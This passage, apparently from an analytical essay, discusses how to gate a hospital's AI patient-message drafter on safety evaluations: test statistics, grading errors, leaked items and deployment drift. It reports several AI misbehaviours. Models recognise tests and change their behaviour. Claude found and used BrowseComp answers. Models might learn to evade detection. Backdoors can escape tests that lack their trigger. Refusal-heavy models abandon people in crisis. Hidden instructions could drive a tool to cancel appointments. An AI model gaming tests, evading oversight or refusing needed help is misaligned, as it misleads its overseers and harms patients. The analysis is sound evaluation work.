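| 1,000 tests, no failures found | Highest likely failure rate | Harmful drafts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent messages, perfect grading | 0.3% | 60 |
| Grader misses half of the harmful drafts | 0.6% | 120 |
| 100 messages sent ten times each | 3% | 590 |

The last row assumes the system always handles a given message the same way, so repeats add no information. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* avoids counting repeats as independent evidence by grouping repeated runs on the same case in its main analysis.

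Grading errors can also produce a misleading pass. Business Standard, summarising Anthropic's advice on evaluation, gives the example of an AI grader that rates an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. Human graders may disagree about the right answer. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed some uncertainty about how to label their test items.

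The test messages must also resemble the ones patients send. If the evaluator drew 1,000 real messages at random, there would be a 37% chance that none described an overdose, because only about 20 of the day's 20,000 do. A system that mishandled every overdose could then pass. The hospital's own test avoids this problem because it contains only emergencies, but a perfect score on it is no evidence that the system can answer a question about vitamins.

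OpenAI similarly warned in a September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Tests that miss the harm

A model can also pass because the test measures the wrong thing. Anthropic observes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), which gives recommendations on this problem.

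One of Anthropic's criticisms is that many tests measure safety by refusal rates. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on such a test and leave people in crisis without help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's view that declining to engage with someone in crisis "is, itself, a failure". Anthropic recommends measuring harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal together.

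*RefusalBench*, a test of biology questions, identified nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% to 91%. A gate that checked only refusals of dangerous prompts would pass all nine.

The hospital's emergency test has the same flaw, because a system that sent everybody to emergency care would get a perfect score. That system would also tell thousands of patients a day to go to hospital about an appointment or a repeat prescription. The hospital therefore needs a second set of test messages, from patients who do not need urgent care, and a separate limit on how many of those patients the drafts may send to emergency care.

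Anthropic also criticises tests that send only one message. People often get harmful information from a model by escalating gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and fail on the fifth. Business Standard describes an example from the paper in which a user presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has another AI model play the user, so that its messages can respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate.

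Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models from five companies. Attacks with a single prompt succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could adapt over several messages, the range was 8% to 88%. These figures come from deliberate attacks, so they do not measure how often ordinary users would get a harmful answer.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers who differed in how much they disclosed and whether they argued. Telling the chatbots in their prompt that they might be talking to a teenager reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. But the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and they failed more often on questions about medication when the teenager pushed back. A gate that allows an overall failure rate of up to 25% would pass a system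 with these results. The hospital should set separate limits for dangerous kinds of message, and its tests of them should include follow-up messages from patients who object to the first reply.

Even broader tests cover only the harms that someone thought of. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in 2025. A backdoored model can also pass any test that doesn't include its trigger.

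### Leaked questions and tuning

A test becomes less informative if its questions appear in the model's training data, because a pass may then reflect familiarity with those questions rather than the ability to handle new ones. *Between Rigor and Reality* lists this leakage as one reason why many public benchmarks are no longer valid.

A model can also get answers while it is taking a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) discusses BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Some of the answers had appeared in academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, so a model could come across them in its search results. In some cases Claude also recognised the test and obtained its answers.

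The hospital wrote its own emergency messages, so they are unlikely to be in the model's training data. But if a technician reads the failed drafts, adds a line to the prompt for each one and reruns the same messages, the score will improve even if the system handles new emergencies no better. Zero failures would then no longer support the 1-in-100 bound, because the calculation assumes nobody adjusted the system to suit those messages.

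A common solution is to keep two sets of test messages. The technician uses one to improve the prompt, and the safety team keeps the other secret for the test the gate relies on. Once the technician has seen the secret messages, the team should move them to the practice set and write replacements. This adds work to frequent testing, which is another argument against a very short age limit.

### Models that recognise tests

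Some models can tell that they are being tested and change their behaviour in response. For its Claude models, Anthropic publishes the share of audit transcripts in which a grader judged that the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes this measure from the system card for Mythos 5.2.

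| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

The post criticises the card for giving little or no indication of whether the effect made the model look safer or less safe. The true rates could also be higher. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

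Good results can be hard to interpret. In June, after reviewing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less undesirable behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR argues that tests before deployment cannot settle whether this has happened, and that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems.

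In an OpenAI study, by contrast, models that often reasoned about how they were being graded obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. If that holds generally, a test may rank two systems correctly even when it gets their failure rates wrong. Such a test would be more useful for a gate that requires each new version to do at least as well as the last than for one that sets an absolute limit on the failure rate, such as 1 in 100.

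Suppose, as a worst case, that the hospital's model recognised 43% of 1,000 test messages and never failed on those. Only the other 570 would show its ordinary behaviour, so zero failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.5%, or 105 harmful drafts a day instead of 60. The hospital's model is probably less able to recognise tests than Mythos 5.2, but nobody has measured this.

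Making the test look like ordinary work reduces the problem. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them. It warns that simulated tool responses can still reveal the test. The hospital's service has no tools, so the hospital could send old patient messages through the system in the usual format, and the model would have few clues that it was being tested.

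*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends testing in increasingly realistic settings, from stored data to a small live trial. One is shadow mode, in which the system processes live work but cannot act on it. The paper's rule is that a claim must not go beyond the most realistic setting used to test it. A signed statement could therefore name that setting, and the hospital could require shadow-mode results before the gate lets drafts reach patients.

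### When every check passes but the risk has changed

Suppose the hospital gives its model its first tool, which passes requests to the appointment system, and the appointment system allows only look-ups. The hospital evaluates the new configured system on 15 October, and the manifest includes the tool's digest. In November an administrator of the appointment system also lets the tool's account cancel appointments, because another program uses the same account. The model could now cancel a patient's cancer treatment by mistake or because a message contained hidden instructions.

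| Condition | On 20 November | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | The evaluation is 36 days old, and nobody has recorded an invalidating change | Pass |
| Integrity | Every file on the hospital's servers matches the manifest | Pass |
| Drift | Patients write about the same things, and the drafts read the same | Pass |

The permission is stored in the appointment system, which the manifest doesn't cover. Irregular's faulty test environments had a similar mismatch between stated and actual internet access. Mirto and colleagues argue more generally that testing components is not enough for systems that use tools, because failures often arise from how the model, its tools and its users interact.

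The hospital could include the account's permissions in the manifest and fetch them from the appointment system at each renewal. It could also test the restriction directly, which works even if the list of permissions is wrong. The gate would use the tool's account to try to cancel an invented appointment and would refuse the lease if the attempt succeeded.

Changes in how people use the drafts are harder to detect. Suppose 60 drafts a day are harmful and staff catch 90% of them, so six reach patients. If a manager then allows routine drafts to go out without review, as many as 60 harmful drafts a day could reach patients, even though the model's failure rate hasn't changed. The gate would still pass the service unless somebody recorded the new procedure as an invalidating change.

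Separate studies may not justify the original figure of six either. One study might find that 0.3% of drafts are harmful, and another that staff catch 90% of errors. If the second study used obvious errors, such as a wrong name, it provides little evidence that staff would notice a plausible but dangerous dose. Reynolds warns about this kind of mismatch between findings.

New information can also change the estimated risk of an unchanged system. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

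### False confidence

Critics could argue that a gate makes people trust a system more than its tests justify. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) describes the underlying mistake as treating the existence of a result as enough evidence that a product is safe. A gate may encourage that mistake because it reduces a long evaluation report to permission to serve, which is all most staff will see.

There is some evidence that organisations claim more than they can support. Reynolds describes companies that advertised that their legal-research tools would not invent information because of how the tools were built. Researchers later found such errors in more than 17% of queries. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually do not explain why their test results show that their models lack dangerous abilities. Neither example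 involves a gate, so they do not show that a gate makes organisations overstate their evidence more.

The main reply is that a gate can, with little effort, stop failures that operators already know how to detect. Comparing digests would very likely have stopped the edit to Grok's prompt within fifteen minutes, whatever its staff believed about the model's safety. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that teams without evaluations tend to find problems only after users do, and that fixing one failure then creates others. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models, though he finds it hard to say whether they are sufficient.

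This reply is strongest for the integrity condition, which takes few resources to check and covers a narrow claim that the gate can verify. It is weaker for recency, because a single expiry at midnight could leave staff with 540 hours of extra writing, and a recent pass on a poor test may prevent nothing. The hospital could limit false confidence by having the gate show staff "tested configuration, evaluated 1 September" instead of "safe".

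Whether the gate does more good than harm depends on how people respond to it. Let *g* be the share of harmful drafts that the gate prevents, and let *c*₀ and *c*₁ be the shares of the remaining harmful drafts that staff catch without and with the gate. Fewer harmful drafts reach patients only if

$$(1 - g)(1 - c_1) < 1 - c_0$$

Suppose staff catch 90% of harmful drafts without the gate but relax once they have it and catch only 80%. The gate then has to prevent more than half of all harmful drafts to reduce the number that reach patients. If it prevents only 20%, that number rises from 6 a day to almost 10. If staff still catch 88%, the gate needs to prevent only about 17%.

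The hospital could measure *c*₀ and *c*₁ by mixing prepared harmful drafts into the ones staff review. A randomly chosen half of the reviewers would see a notice that the system had passed its gate. The software would have to stop any prepared draft that a reviewer approved from reaching a patient. If the drafts can be treated as independent, about 200 drafts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% with the same probability would take about 3,800 in each group.

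Estimating *g* requires a different comparison. The hospital could introduce the gate at some clinics before others, in random order. Graders who don't know which clinics have the gate would then count the harmful drafts in a sample from each clinic. Major failures may be too rare to appear in such a trial, so it would also help to replay the records of past incidents through the gate, using thresholds set before anyone looks at those records.
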